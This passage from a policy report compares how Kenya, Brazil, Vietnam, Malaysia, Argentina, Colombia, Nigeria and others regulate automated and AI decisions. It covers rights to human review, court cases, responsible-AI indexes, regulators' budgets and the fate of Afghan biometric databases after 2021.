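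The word "solely" creates a loophole in both countries' laws, and in Brazil's. Telangana's officials could reject the software's findings, so a lawyer for the state could argue that the decisions weren't solely automated. If that argument succeeded, Bismillah Bee would have had no claim under a law like Kenya's, even though nobody seems to have checked who owned the car. An agency can escape such a law by adding a clerk who approves everything. The experiments on automation bias suggest that this kind of approval is common even among trained people who are trying to do better. Kenya's guidance addresses the problem with a standard of "meaningful human involvement", but a court would still have to decide how much attention from a clerk counts as meaningful.

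### Brazil takes out the human

Article 20 of Brazil's data protection law gives people the right to request a review of solely automated decisions that affect their interests, including decisions that profile them as workers, consumers or borrowers. The law, *Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados Pessoais (LGPD)* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2018), binds both public and private bodies. Congress had added a paragraph requiring a human to carry out the review, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed it in July 2019. One of the official reasons, reproduced by the law firm Mayer Brown (2019), was that the requirement would make many companies' business models unviable.

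On 2 October 2019, Brazil's Congress let stand the veto of a requirement that humans review automated decisions. Overturning it would have taken the votes of 257 deputies and 41 senators. As a result, another machine can carry out the review, according to *Congresso aprecia veto sobre revisão de decisões automatizadas* (2019) by Serpro, the federal government's data-processing company.

A review by machine can still help when the record is wrong. If an interviewer recorded a car that the family doesn't own, someone can correct the entry and run the formula again. But the review can't help someone like the Colombian street vendor, whose record was already correct.

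The veto's supporters were reasonably concerned about cost, since a lender that refuses a million small loans a year can't give each applicant an hour with a loan officer. But the vetoed paragraph applied only to people who asked for a review, and Congress could have limited it to larger decisions. The veto also removed the human reviewer from government decisions, where the official justification, which was about business models, hardly applies.

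### Vietnam's duties without a claimant

Vietnam's law is the most ambitious of the five. In the translation published by the government's news portal (VGP, *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), Article 4 requires human oversight and the capacity to intervene in "all decisions and actions" of AI systems. The law bans obstructing, disabling or falsifying oversight. In public administration, the official who makes a decision remains responsible for reviewing the system's output. An agency that uses a high-risk system must write an impact assessment that covers human oversight, and publish all of it except secrets and personal data.

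Organisations owe nearly all of these duties to the state. People affected by a high-risk system can expect a general description of how it works and a warning about its risks, but the AI law gives them no individual right to an explanation of a particular decision or to a new decision. It also explicitly exempts providers from disclosing source code, detailed algorithms or parameters. A Vietnamese family in the Murang'a couple's position could learn that a formula exists, but not how much its radio had added to the bill.

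The law normally requires an organisation using a high-risk system to pay compensation for damage the system causes, even if everybody has followed the rules. The other four don't clearly offer this. Under this rule, a claimant doesn't have to find the flaw in the software or show that an official was careless, which would be very hard in a country with few independent experts. They still have to prove the damage and what caused it.

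The Ministry of Science and Technology leads both enforcement and the government's efforts to develop AI. Providers classify the risk of their own systems, and the ministry can inspect them later. This saves scarce staff, but it leaves the ministry to find dangerous systems in an industry it is also meant to promote.

It is also too early to judge the law by its results. Systems already in use before March 2026 have until 1 March 2027 to comply, and those in health, education and finance have until 1 September 2027. An old hospital system could therefore lawfully operate without the new safeguards in December 2026, unless the authorities found a risk of serious harm and ordered it to stop. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam Artificial Intelligence Law foundation and outlook* (2026) adds that the government still needs to clarify several vague points.

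### Malaysia's competent reviewer

In 2025 Malaysia's data protection commissioner proposed rights to refuse a solely automated decision, to be told about it and to request human review. But the right to review would not have applied where a contract or a law made the processing necessary, or where the person had given explicit consent, according to Christopher & Lee Ong's *Public Consultation Papers Issued for Upcoming Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2025).

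The final guideline, issued on 30 April 2026, is weaker. Rajah & Tann's *Launch of Personal Data Protection Guideline for Automated Decision-Making and Profiling* describes the human reviewer as a best practice that organisations using AI "may wish to consider". The reviewer should be "proactive, purposeful, authoritative and competent". Hogan Lovells' *Malaysia issues three data protection risk management guides* (2026) confirms that the guideline isn't legally binding, though it shows what the regulator expects. People can withdraw their consent, but someone who needs a loan gains little by stopping the lender from assessing their application.

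Malaysia's guideline counts a decision as "solely" automated even if a person types in the data and the machine does the rest. This is a better definition than the looser one in Kenya's law, but the guideline is unenforceable, unlike the Kenyan section.

The underlying Act doesn't apply to government agencies (LexBlog, *Malaysia JPDP publishes guidelines on DPIA, privacy by design*, 2026), so none of this helps anyone against the state. A planned AI Governance Bill could change that. According to the July 2026 consultation paper, summarised in Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia public consultation on the AI Governance Bill* (2026), the Bill would exempt personal use and national security but not welfare or health agencies. It would also create a central authority with powers to investigate, and one of its principles is that AI must not place important decisions entirely beyond human review.

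The paper's definition of harm may exclude many of the cases that matter most to poor households. It lists death, bodily injury, unlawful deprivation of a fundamental liberty and breach of a written law. An inflated insurance premium fits none of the first three, and it fits the last only if the overcharge is illegal. A system that can't foreseeably cause one of these harms counts as low risk, so it carries lighter duties and no specific requirement for human oversight.

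The Star's *Gobind* (2026) reports that Malaysia's government expected to table the bill early in 2027. Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026) reports that the digital minister was still telling parliament in late November 2026 what the bill would contain. For now, Malaysians have no enforceable right to a competent reviewer.

### Buenos Aires and the cameras

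In 2019 the city of Buenos Aires began using facial recognition cameras to search for fugitives. Police detained 1,648 people as a result, and 141 of them (about one in 12) weren't wanted for anything, according to the claimants' figures reported in Canal Abierto's *Revés judicial para el Gran Hermano porteño* (2023).

ODIA, a non-profit group that works on law and technology, sued in 2020 using an *amparo*, a fast procedure for protecting constitutional rights. The Centre for Legal and Social Studies (CELS) joined the case. The court accepted that ODIA could sue because the system threatened a right to privacy that residents share, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Judge declares Buenos Aires’ Fugitive Facial Recognition System Unconstitutional* explains. Neither group therefore had to find a wrongly arrested person willing to act as the claimant. This matters because most people who walk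 past a camera never learn how the software processed their faces.

The first judge refused to suspend the system, but an appeal court sided with ODIA, and in April 2022 Judge Roberto Gallardo ordered the suspension. The city then had him removed from the case, according to La Nación's *Reconocimiento facial* (2022). His replacement, Elena Liberatori, also ruled against the city that September, in *O.D.I.A. y otros contra GCBA sobre amparo* (2022). She declared the system unconstitutional and barred its use until the legally required control and oversight mechanisms were in place. The appeal court confirmed her ruling in April 2023, about three years after the case began.

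The city already had a law providing for oversight, so the judge could compare the law's requirements with what the city had set up, without deciding how accurate face recognition ought to be. Some of the strongest evidence also required no knowledge of how the software recognises a face. The city could lawfully search only for people on a national list of fugitives, but CELS's *The Court of Appeals of the City of Buenos Aires confirmed the unconstitutionality of the use of the Fugitive Facial Recognition System* (2023) reports that it had searched for more than 15,000 people who weren't on it. Comparing two lists is enough to find them. The court could also draw on outside expertise, including a brief from the regional digital rights group Derechos Digitales, *Argentina amicus curiae en relación con el expediente 182908/2020-0*.

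The rulings did not address some questions. In *Sistema de Reconocimiento Facial de Prófugos*, Costa calls the purchase of the software and the secrecy around it "blind spots" in the appeal judgment.

The city has kept the cameras' face recognition off, but it had already stopped before Gallardo's order, as city officials told the court. He suspended it anyway because they could have switched it back on. The order only had to prevent a restart, which is easier than making a police force give up a tool it uses every day.

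Building the missing oversight has proved much harder than keeping the system off. In February 2024 the court extended the suspension because the parties still couldn't agree on how to audit the software. The court told the city and the campaign groups to work out an institutional framework and a budget together, according to Biometric Update's *Buenos Aires’ controversial facial recognition network remains in limbo*. The system was still suspended at the end of 2025, but similar ones were spreading through Argentina's provinces (Brodersen 2025, *Reconocimiento facial*). Amnesty International's *Estado de vigilancia* (2026) describes a wider expansion of surveillance technology under the national government. The court's order binds only the city, so it can't stop either trend.

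### Code, irises and privacy policies

Colombia's National Digital Agency refused to give Juan Carlos Upegui, a legal scholar, the source code of CoronApp, the government's Covid app. The Constitutional Court ruled in his favour in ruling T-067 of 2025, treating the code as public information. Under Colombia's transparency law, an agency must justify withholding such information, so the person asking doesn't have to prove that the code contains a fault.

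The ruling came almost five years after the app's launch and more than two years after the health emergency ended, too late to help anyone the app had misjudged during the pandemic. It is more valuable as a precedent, particularly for the next person who asks how a public system works. It is unclear how far the agency has complied, but when a court orders the release of code, the person who requested it can easily check whether it has arrived.

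In Kenya, people queued in 2023 to have their irises scanned by Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that uses the scans to prove that users are human and offered tokens worth about 7,000 shillings in return. The government suspended the project that August. The Katiba Institute, which campaigns for constitutional rights, took the case to the High Court. In May 2025, Justice Roselyne Aburili barred the companies behind Worldcoin from collecting more biometric data without a proper impact assessment and valid consent. She also ordered them to delete the data they had already collected within seven days, under the data regulator's supervision.

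Both grounds are in the Data Protection Act. Section 31 requires an assessment before any high-risk processing begins, and section 32 puts the burden of proving consent on the organisation that relies on it. The judge didn't have to evaluate the iris scanner, because a missing or inadequate assessment is visible in the file, and a payment that many people badly needed is a good reason to doubt that they consented freely.

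Deletion is much harder to verify than a suspension, which anyone can check by seeing whether the queues have returned. Only a skilled inspector with access to the company's servers, which may be abroad, can tell whether a copy remains. The order's effectiveness therefore depended on the quality of the regulator's inspection.

The largest sums come from Nigeria, where regulators acted first. The Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission investigated WhatsApp's privacy policy for 38 months, with help from the data protection authority. In July 2024 it fined WhatsApp's owner, Meta, $220 million, and a specialist tribunal upheld the penalty in April 2025. The data protection authority separately fined Meta $32.8 million over its use of personal data for advertising. Meta challenged that fine in court, and the two sides settled in October 2025.

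These figures are the penalties officials announced, which may differ from what Meta paid, and a settlement can replace part of a fine with promises. The consumer commission had ordered Meta to give Nigerian users more control over how WhatsApp shares their data, which matters more to them than the money. To check whether that happened, someone would have to test the settings on Nigerian accounts and trace where the data goes. The dispute concerned the data that feeds automated systems, not a decision that such a system had made about anyone, so it is weak evidence of whether a Nigerian could get a wrong decision reversed.

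### Why judges sometimes act first

A regulator can put off a difficult complaint indefinitely, particularly one about a ministry that controls the regulator's budget, but a court normally has to give some answer to a case that meets its rules. Courts are also harder to silence than a regulator with a single head. In Buenos Aires, the city managed to remove one judge, but the case continued and the next judge reached a similar conclusion.

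The judges in these cases also asked questions that a court with no statisticians can answer: whether an oversight mechanism existed, whether a company had assessed the risks, or whether an agency had a good reason for secrecy. But the losing side may be able to comply with paperwork alone. The Kenyan ruling didn't decide whether paying poor people for iris scans is acceptable in principle, and a better-prepared company could return with a thicker assessment. This is the mimicry that Pritchett and colleagues describe, and a court that checks only whether a document exists could encourage it.

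Nigeria shows that a determined regulator can do what courts did elsewhere. A regulator may even be better at long investigations, since it can demand internal documents and doesn't have to wait for someone to sue. Each of the three court cases depended on a claimant with legal expertise and patience, and none began with a poor person challenging a decision about their own life. Where no organisations have that expertise and patience, independent judges may never receive a case.

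### Foreign companies and the state as opponents

Politicians risk little by confronting a foreign company, because it has no voters and a large fine may be popular. The government can also block the company's product, as Kenya did with Worldcoin long before the court ruled. But if a court fines a ministry, the money moves from one public account to another and the officials responsible pay nothing. The health premium litigation has not yet changed any household's bill, although the same Data Protection Act applies to the Social Health Authority, which sends the bills. A petitioner could use the Worldcoin approach and ask the authority for the impact assessment of its formula.

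In other ways, the law is harder to enforce against a foreign company. It may have no office or assets in the country. Vietnam's law addresses this by requiring foreign providers of high-risk systems to have a legal contact there, and in some cases a commercial presence. A large company can also threaten to leave. During the Nigerian dispute, Meta warned that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram, on which many small traders depend. A country with far fewer users than Nigeria would have had less bargaining power.

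The state can't leave the country, and its servers and staff are usually within reach of its own courts, so an order against it is easier to carry out if officials are willing to obey. If they aren't, a court has few options, because it depends on other parts of the same state to enforce its orders. The city of Buenos Aires is a relatively favourable case because it is a local government and had already turned the system off. None of these cases tested whether a court could make a national security service shut down a system it was using and wanted to keep.

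### The people who never appear in the record

Under Kenya's section 35, a person can ask for reconsideration of an automated decision after the agency has notified them of it. If the agency breaks the law by not sending the notice, the person may never learn that there is anything to challenge. Someone refused a loan, a job interview or a food card may blame bad luck or a rude clerk. The agencies that break this rule most often can therefore have the fewest recorded complaints.

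Even the Buenos Aires figures have this gap. The 141 people found out because police stopped them, but the more than 15,000 people the city had unlawfully searched for had no such warning, and their number was revealed through the case. Judgments also leave out people who stayed away from a demonstration because they thought the cameras might recognise them.

The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of harm. Suppose an agency makes 100,000 wrong decisions and tells 20% of the people affected that software was involved. If 5% of those people complain and 1% of the complaints reach court, there will be ten cases. A second agency that makes just as many mistakes but tells only 2% of people will face one case, assuming the same rates of complaint and litigation. A minister could then wrongly cite the lower number of lawsuits as evidence that the second system works better.

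Published judgments also omit most settlements and rarely report what happened after the order. Inspectors could find some of the missing cases by taking a random sample of an agency's automated decisions and asking the people affected whether they received a notice and understood that they could object. A regulator could do this without examining any code, provided the agency had to hand over its list of decisions.

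## Surveys and indexes of regulators' capacity

A regulator needs inspectors, a budget and access to agencies' files to check a sample of automated decisions. Two international indexes compare how prepared countries are to govern AI. Figures on regulators' budgets, staff and casework sometimes give the opposite impression from the index scores, so readers need to consider both.

### How the indexes are built

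The Global Index on Responsible AI comes from the Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank. For the 2026 edition, local researchers in 135 countries looked for public evidence of laws, strategies, government programmes and campaigning between November 2023 and September 2025. Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, the methodology paper, explain how they turn this evidence into a score out of 100:

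score = (0.6*P* + 0.1*C* + 0.3*E*) × penalty

*P* measures AI policy on 17 topics, including transparency, human oversight and redress. *C* measures the involvement of civil-society groups. *E* covers wider conditions such as the rule of law and access to public information, which other organisations have already measured. The penalty reduces the score by 4–10% if there is credible evidence that the government has used AI in ways the index treats as unacceptable, such as mass biometric surveillance.

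In the main report of the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026), the average country scored about 35. Its country table shows that 48 of the 135 countries, or 36%, scored 25 or less. These scores can't show whether countries have improved since the first edition, in 2024, because the researchers rebuilt the index. National AI strategies have become more common, however. About 39% of countries had one in the first edition, according to *AI Governance Fails to Deliver* (Global Center on AI Governance, 2024), and 54% had one or something equivalent in the second.

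A group of Chinese research institutions produces the other index, the AI Governance International Evaluation (AGILE) Index. It began with 14 countries and now covers more than 40, using 43 legal, institutional and social indicators. In the 2025 edition, high-income countries led middle-income ones by over 40 percentage points in their capacity to implement regulation, according to the World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025). That comparison includes no figure for the poorest countries, where regulators probably have the fewest resources.

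The World Economic Forum article also reports that countries with public data on AI governance score much higher for their institutions, and concludes that transparency drives progress. That may be true, but richer states can afford both better institutions and better websites for publishing data. Researchers who rely on public documents will also find more evidence to count in a country's favor if it publishes a lot.

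### What a strategy is worth

The Global Index awards up to 22 points for each policy topic, with up to 16 for official documents and six for government initiatives. A non-binding strategy that applies to both government and private bodies earns at least 10 points for every topic it covers, even if nobody has started to carry it out. A binding law earns at most 12 for its legal form. Documents also earn small bonuses for their contents. For example, a strategy gains a quarter of a point for including a budget, even if the government never provides the money.

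Tunisia shows how much a published strategy can change a country's rank. It scored zero for AI policy and 16.4 overall, which put it 110th. A strategy that covered one topic in each of the index's five subject areas, and earned 10 points for each, would raise its overall score to about 24.6 and its rank to 88th if other countries' scores stayed the same. A strategy covering all 17 topics would raise its score to 43.6 and its rank to 42nd. Tunisia could make either gain without hiring an inspector or correcting any decisions.

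The index includes initiatives to show whether a government is acting on its promises, but it scores them only by number. Each earns two points, up to three initiatives, so three training workshops score the same as three independent oversight bodies.

The penalty for misuse is also small. A country with 40 points loses 1.6 points for one documented case, roughly what it could gain by adding a topic to its strategy. A country whose journalists can't investigate the government may lose no points.

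Adeleke and colleagues say that the index doesn't assess whether any of these measures work. The counts behind the scores are more useful for judging oversight. Adams and colleagues found that 53% of countries had a law, policy or strategy that dealt with human oversight of AI, but only 26% had a government initiative on it. Of the 39 African countries, 15 had such a law, policy or strategy and five had an initiative. None of the 39 had a framework requiring the government to disclose its own algorithms.

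Among the 104 countries with at least one active framework, 70 had run training courses or workshops to implement it, but only 28 had set up an independent oversight body. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* reports a similar contrast in Africa, where there was evidence of implementation for 66% of frameworks on labour and skills, but for only 20% in the group of topics that includes transparency and human oversight.

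### Promised offices and missing money

Rwanda's national AI policy, approved in April 2023, would cost an estimated $76.5 million over five years. By the end of that year the government had raised $1.2 million, or 1.6% of the total, according to Pursuit. That figure covers only the policy's first months, and it is unclear how much Rwanda has raised since. The office meant to run the policy still hadn't opened three years after its approval, which is a better sign of trouble.

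Other governments have also been slow. Ghana's cabinet approved the country's AI strategy only in February 2026, more than two years after its launch, and in April the Responsible AI Office promised in the strategy still did not exist. Indonesia had not yet set up its ethics council either.

Bangladesh's policy, released in early 2026, is more ambitious than any of these. It proposes seven regulatory bodies, compulsory impact assessments for high-risk systems and an oversight committee with court-like powers. In the Pursuit article, Shoumya Chowdhury and Anmita Das, both former Bangladeshi civil servants, expect one of the seven, a data governance authority, to start with about a dozen officials on loan from the government's technology division, most with no background in machine learning. The EU's AI Office has about 140 staff and can also rely on national authorities.

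Training borrowed staff in machine learning doesn't make them independent, because their careers still depend on the division that lent them. An official who expects to return there in two years has a good reason not to rule against it.

Bangladesh ranks 101st in the Global Index, which uses evidence collected before the policy came out. If the government adopts the policy, Bangladesh should get credit for the text in the next edition, even if none of the seven bodies has opened.

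Kenya estimated that its AI strategy would cost 152 billion shillings over five years. But Kimumwe, writing for the African digital rights group CIPESA, found no dedicated money for it in the 2026/27 budget. The entire technology sector received 8.6 billion shillings, mainly for broadband, digital skills and online government services. That is less than a third of the strategy's average annual cost. Most other African strategies contain no cost estimate, so nobody can calculate how far short their funding falls.

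In many countries the existing data protection regulators would have to supervise AI. Kimumwe argues that they are often badly placed to do so because many have no clear source of funding and answer to political appointees rather than to parliament. A minister who controls the regulator's budget may be able to prevent an investigation of the ministry's software by approving next year's money late. Kimumwe gives an informed description of a common weakness but doesn't count how many regulators have it.

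Responsibility for AI can also be split among several agencies. Rwanda's policy divides it among the AI office, which has not yet opened, the utilities regulator and the cybersecurity authority. In Ethiopia, an AI institute, a technology ministry, the communications regulator, the health ministry and the central bank all have a role. Specialists in each field may understand its risks better, but a household with a complaint could spend months finding out which office should hear it.

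Nigeria has a working data protection regulator and a law with real penalties, but the regulator hears from only a fraction of the organisations it supervises. It received 41,000 audit filings and registrations in 2026, up from 630 in its first year. Its head, Vincent Olatunji, said this was still less than 5% of the expected number, according to EconoTimes' *NDPC Chief Says Compliance Filings Were Below 5% of Expected Level*. That implies an expected total of more than 820,000, but Olatunji didn't explain the basis for that total.

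Even complete filing wouldn't prove that organisations follow the law, because a company can file and still ignore people who contest its decisions. The low rate matters because a regulator that doesn't know who holds people's data can't choose whom to inspect, and must wait for complaints or newspaper reports. The commission could still pursue Meta, which is well known, but a small lender that scores customers with an app is much easier to miss.

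Nigeria ranks 38th in the Global Index, one place above New Zealand. New Zealand's score for conditions such as the rule of law is twice Nigeria's, but Nigeria gets far more points for its policies.

### A low rank and a regulator that fines ministries

South Africa is almost the reverse of Nigeria. It ranks 77th, largely because it scores only 10.8 out of 100 for AI policy. But its Information Regulator, which enforces both data protection and access to information, is accountable to parliament and has used its powers against the government. In July 2023 it fined the justice department 5 million rand (about $270,000). The department had let its antivirus and other security licences lapse, suffered a ransomware attack, and then missed the regulator's deadline for fixing the problems. In December 2024 the regulator fined the education department the same amount over the publication of school-leaving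 results in newspapers, and the department contested the fine in court. The regulator has also begun to penalise companies.

None of these cases concerned a decision made by AI, but they show that a regulator in a middle-income country can order a ministry to act and punish it for refusing. If a government algorithm made a wrong decision about someone, that person would probably get more help from such a regulator than from a new national strategy.

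The table compares the index with what is known about regulators and budgets in seven countries.

| Country | Rank out of 135 | AI policy score | Regulators and money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 38 | 51.2 | Filings below 5% of the expected number in 2026 |
| Kenya | 50 | 38.2 | No dedicated money for the AI strategy in 2026/27 |
| Indonesia | 53 | 31.5 | Ethics council not set up by April 2026 |
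| Ghana | 56 | 36.3 | Responsible AI Office not set up by April 2026 |
| Rwanda | 66 | 28.5 | 1.6% of the policy's cost raised by the end of 2023 |
| South Africa | 77 | 10.8 | Regulator has fined two government departments |
| Bangladesh | 101 | 12.9 | Seven regulatory bodies proposed in 2026 |

Seven countries are too few to show that countries with high scores tend to have weak regulators, and the last column compares quite different things. South Africa's rank is also unusually sensitive to the method. Adeleke and colleagues calculate that it could be anywhere from 48th to 79th under other reasonable ways of combining the data. The table is a reason not to use the index to measure enforcement, especially for countries in the middle of the ranking.

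### Europe is late too

Rich countries have also struggled to build regulators as fast as they write laws. EU member states had until August 2025 to name the bodies that would enforce the AI Act, but according to Pursuit only eight of the 27 had formally done so. The technical standards companies need to prove compliance were also late. In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

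The Global Index nevertheless credits EU members with binding European law on ten topics, including human oversight. The AI Act accounts for 51 of the 76 cases in which a country's rules on a topic became enforceable between the two editions. European governments therefore received points for protections that few of them were ready to enforce.

This makes it harder to treat a missing AI regulator in Accra or Jakarta as proof of a weak state. New regulators take years to set up almost everywhere. But a delay does less damage where other institutions already work. A German treated unfairly by a bank's software can go to an established data protection authority or a court while the government sets up its AI regulator. In a country without those alternatives, the missing regulator might have been the only place to complain.

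Robert Opp and Vilas Dhar, who each wrote a foreword to Adams and colleagues' report, disagree about why poorer countries enforce less. Opp, of the UN Development Programme, attributes low implementation to shortages of infrastructure, finance and technical staff, as well as to weak bargaining power. Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, attributes it almost entirely to weak bargaining power. He argues that these countries have the imagination and legal skill to write binding rules, but depend on foreign technology they can't yet replace.

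Dhar's example is Peru, whose binding AI decree covers 13 of the index's topics and requires human review. The decree shows that a middle-income country can write a demanding law, but the government published it too recently to show that Peru can enforce it, only three weeks before the index stopped collecting evidence. Bargaining power also explains more about a state's dealings with foreign companies than about its own software. For example, no technology firm stops Kenya's health authority from publishing how many appeals it has granted.

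### Who pays for the rules

Governments that can't afford to write an AI strategy often accept help, sometimes from companies the strategy will affect. According to Pursuit, a Google report guided Nigeria's 2025 strategy. It recommended that organisations choose cloud services first, which would bring business to Google's cloud division. Pursuit also cites the journal Just Security, which reported that Google committed $2.1 million to developing the strategy.

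This is a clear conflict of interest, but it doesn't prove that the money changed the strategy. Nigeria might have chosen the cloud anyway, because a government data centre is expensive and risky to run. Indonesia's national data centre suffered a major breach in 2024. Nigerian officials have also shown that they will confront a large technology company by fining Meta, though that doesn't show they would resist Google's advice on a draft strategy. Comparing drafts from before and after the payment would provide stronger evidence, as would checking whether countries without Google's money made the same choice.

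Defenders of such partnerships can also point out that the advisers have real expertise, and that many governments have few other sources of it and already struggle to judge suppliers' proposals. But these governments are also the least able to notice when advice favours the adviser. They could at least publish who paid for each draft and what those funders recommended, and get a second opinion from someone with no product to sell.

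Donors and international organisations have less obvious interests. Ghana, Rwanda and Bangladesh all worked with UNESCO and GIZ, Germany's development agency, neither of which sells cloud storage. Critics usually complain that such advisers bring a European model. Kimumwe notes that African governments have tended to copy texts from richer countries, often with little public consultation, and then struggled to implement them. A government can reject the model, but funding may be available only for projects that follow it.

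Donors may have more influence over which parts of a strategy are carried out. Dhar, who runs a foundation that funds this field, admits that funders have favoured courses, meetings and literacy campaigns because these are easy to measure and few people object to them. They have been slower to pay for oversight bodies willing to challenge governments and companies. Africa's implementation rates, 66% for labour and skills and 20% for the group that includes transparency and oversight, fit this explanation. They also fit a simpler one, that ministers prefer training courses to inspectors.

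A donor who wanted to support enforcement could pay for a regulator's inspectors for five years and fix the amount in advance, so that neither the donor nor a minister could withdraw it over a particular case. The regulator would still need other funding when the grant ended.

Canadian and British public money paid for most of the Global Index. Its data and scoring rules are public, so anyone who thinks that strategies earn too many points can change the weights and recalculate the ranking.

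### One regulator and a few sectors

Chowdhury and Das suggest that developing countries start with one well-funded regulator that has real authority and concentrates on two or three sectors instead of the whole economy. They also recommend training civil servants before agencies introduce AI, and making government databases able to exchange information.

One argument for a single regulator is that it leaves more posts for inspectors. Suppose a government can pay for 28 posts, and every separate body needs a director, a lawyer and an accountant. Seven bodies would have seven inspectors between them, while a single body would have 25. The inspectors could also learn from one another's cases, and people would know where to complain.

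Concentrating on a few sectors has a similar advantage. If 25 inspectors can each examine four systems a year, they can cover 100. In a country with 600 government and commercial systems, they would reach each one about once every six years. If 150 of those systems are in health and welfare, a regulator that inspected only these could return every 18 months, soon enough to check whether an agency had obeyed its last order.

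Nobody has tested this proposal against a broader one, and the examples are mixed. Rwanda's policy already concentrates on specific problems, such as access to health care and farm productivity, yet its oversight office still hadn't opened. A modest plan costs less, but a government can fail to fund that too. Nigeria's law requires only organisations of "major importance" to register, and the regulator still hears from only a small share of those it expects.

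A single regulator is also easier to capture. A minister who can dismiss its head may be able to end an investigation with one phone call, which would be harder if several bodies were involved. South Africa's regulator answers to parliament, an arrangement that reduces this risk where parliament is reasonably independent of the government. Where it is not, a country might be better off with one inspection body and a separate ombudsman or court to hear complaints about that body.

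Linking government databases before proper checks are in place could do harm. Officials need reliable records to correct mistakes, but in Telangana, linked databases meant one wrong match could threaten a family's food, pension and housing. A country with few inspectors might do better to keep some systems separate until people can see and correct the data each one holds about them.

Choosing the sectors is probably the hardest part. Adams and colleagues found credible evidence of unacceptable government uses of AI in 35 countries, and more than half the cases involved mass biometric surveillance. A government that sets its own priorities is likely to pick health or farming and leave out the police. Donors might agree, since a project on crop advice causes less trouble than one on cameras.

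The legislature can limit this problem by narrowing the regulator's inspections but not people's rights. Everyone would keep the right to an explanation and a review, and could take the police to court even if the regulator did not plan to inspect the force. The law could also require the regulator to choose which sectors to inspect by how many people a mistake could deprive of food, medical treatment or liberty, and to publish its reasons.

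## Case reports from wars and changes of regime

Even a regulator with enough inspectors and sensible priorities depends on the government letting it work, and on whoever runs an AI system next year accepting today's rules. Training and new laws can help when a regulator lacks skill or authority, but they don't constrain an armed group that takes over the ministry.

Weak regulators and unskilled staff mostly let a system's mistakes last longer, but instability can make even an accurate system dangerous, because new rulers may use it against the people it was meant to serve. Most of the evidence concerns identity databases and the software that matches fingerprints, irises and faces against them, rather than formulas used to make decisions about people. But welfare and security agencies use these records to decide who gets help and whom to arrest.

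### What foreign donors built in Afghanistan

The United States and its allies spent hundreds of millions of dollars on Afghan databases over two decades, according to Bajak's Associated Press report *U.S.-built databases, biometric data a potential tool of the Taliban* (2021). After the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, researchers tried to find out what had happened to the databases. Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans* (March 2022) examines six systems. The table combines its findings with Bajak's.

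| System | Main backers | Contents | Evidence on Taliban access |
|---|---|---|---|
| National identity card (e-Tazkira) | US, EU, World Bank | Relatives, ethnicity, religion, profession, fingerprints, iris scans | The Taliban government runs it |
| US military biometric database | US Defense Department | Biometrics of at least 2.5 million people in Afghanistan | The Taliban reportedly seized handheld scanners that store some records |
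| Afghan police and army biometric database | Afghan government, with FBI support | 8.5 million records, including civilians | A US official says the Pentagon wiped it |
| Army and police payroll | US Defense Department | More than 40 details per person, including addresses and relatives | Accounts conflict |
| Intelligence service payroll | US | Similar details about intelligence staff | A former official says the Taliban have it, but nobody has verified this |
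| Supreme Court payroll | Possibly the EU | Judges' biometrics, addresses, families and cars | Judges believe the Taliban use it |

The Afghan army and police payroll system was a tool of oversight. Commanders had been collecting salaries for "ghost soldiers" who didn't exist, and the Pentagon wanted a record that auditors could check. The system cost $64.8 million, according to *DOD's Salary Payments to the Afghan Ministry of Defense* (2022), an audit by the US inspector general for Afghan reconstruction (SIGAR). It recorded soldiers' home villages and families, and the names and addresses of two people who had vouched for each recruit. Besides helping auditors confirm that a soldier was real, these details could help an enemy find him.

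The system's original purpose was to protect the government against fraud, and it did so only in part. In 175,195 records, the auditors found 7,100 duplicate national identity numbers and one man listed as joining the army in 2050. They questioned $232 million in salary payments, most of which the US command had calculated outside the system. Soldiers nevertheless bore the risk created by such a detailed database.

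It is unclear whether the payroll could identify people by their fingerprints. Two contractors told Bajak that it could search a linked biometric database, and Human Rights Watch says engineers connected the two systems in early 2021. SIGAR found no electronic connection between them, but its data ended in February 2021, so the link may have come later. The link matters because a traveller at a checkpoint can deny being someone named on the payroll, but a fingerprint match could identify them even if they carried false papers.

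The safeguards mostly controlled officials of the old government. Regional offices, for example, could see only their own region's identity records, though authorised staff in Kabul could see everyone's. Afghanistan had no data protection law. A review that President Ashraf Ghani ordered in 2015 had found problems with how identity data was stored and transmitted. Human Rights Watch asked the US government, the EU, the World Bank and several companies what precautions they had taken. Only one company replied, and it didn't allow its answer to be published.

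Many of the Afghans in the database understood the danger well before 2021, and some took precautions. A former deputy commander in the armed forces had registered for his identity card as a farmer, and five of the six judges Human Rights Watch interviewed had concealed their profession. Minorities feared that recording ethnicity and religion could make them targets, and disputes over whether to do so had delayed the card for most of a decade.

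### What the Taliban did with the data

A former military commander still in Afghanistan told Human Rights Watch that the Taliban detained him for 12 days in November 2021, took his fingerprints and scanned his irises. He said they threatened to kill him if the scan confirmed that he had been in the military. The device found no match, and they eventually let him go.

His account is good evidence that the Taliban tried to identify soldiers this way, but not that they had a working database. The device may not have held his record, or the men using it may not have known how to search it. Biometric Update's *Evidence of Taliban attempting biometric searches leaves data access unclear* reached a similar conclusion from the Human Rights Watch research.

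A former Afghan intelligence officer later told SIGAR that fingerprint matches had led to the arrest of many former soldiers, police and intelligence staff, according to Fox News. If this one person's account is accurate, some searches worked. The judges' evidence is less direct. One judge said that Taliban members searched for her at her mother's home, an address she believed appeared only in the Supreme Court's records, though a neighbour or colleague might also have known it.

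Accounts conflict on whether the Taliban could use the army and police payroll database. An unnamed former official told a journalist that they could. But a former government adviser told Human Rights Watch that ministry staff had lost access a week before Kabul fell and believed the US had taken the servers abroad. Bajak reports that the new authorities phoned people who had developed the database and summoned them to the Defence Ministry, which suggests that the Taliban wanted the system and needed help with it, at least at first.

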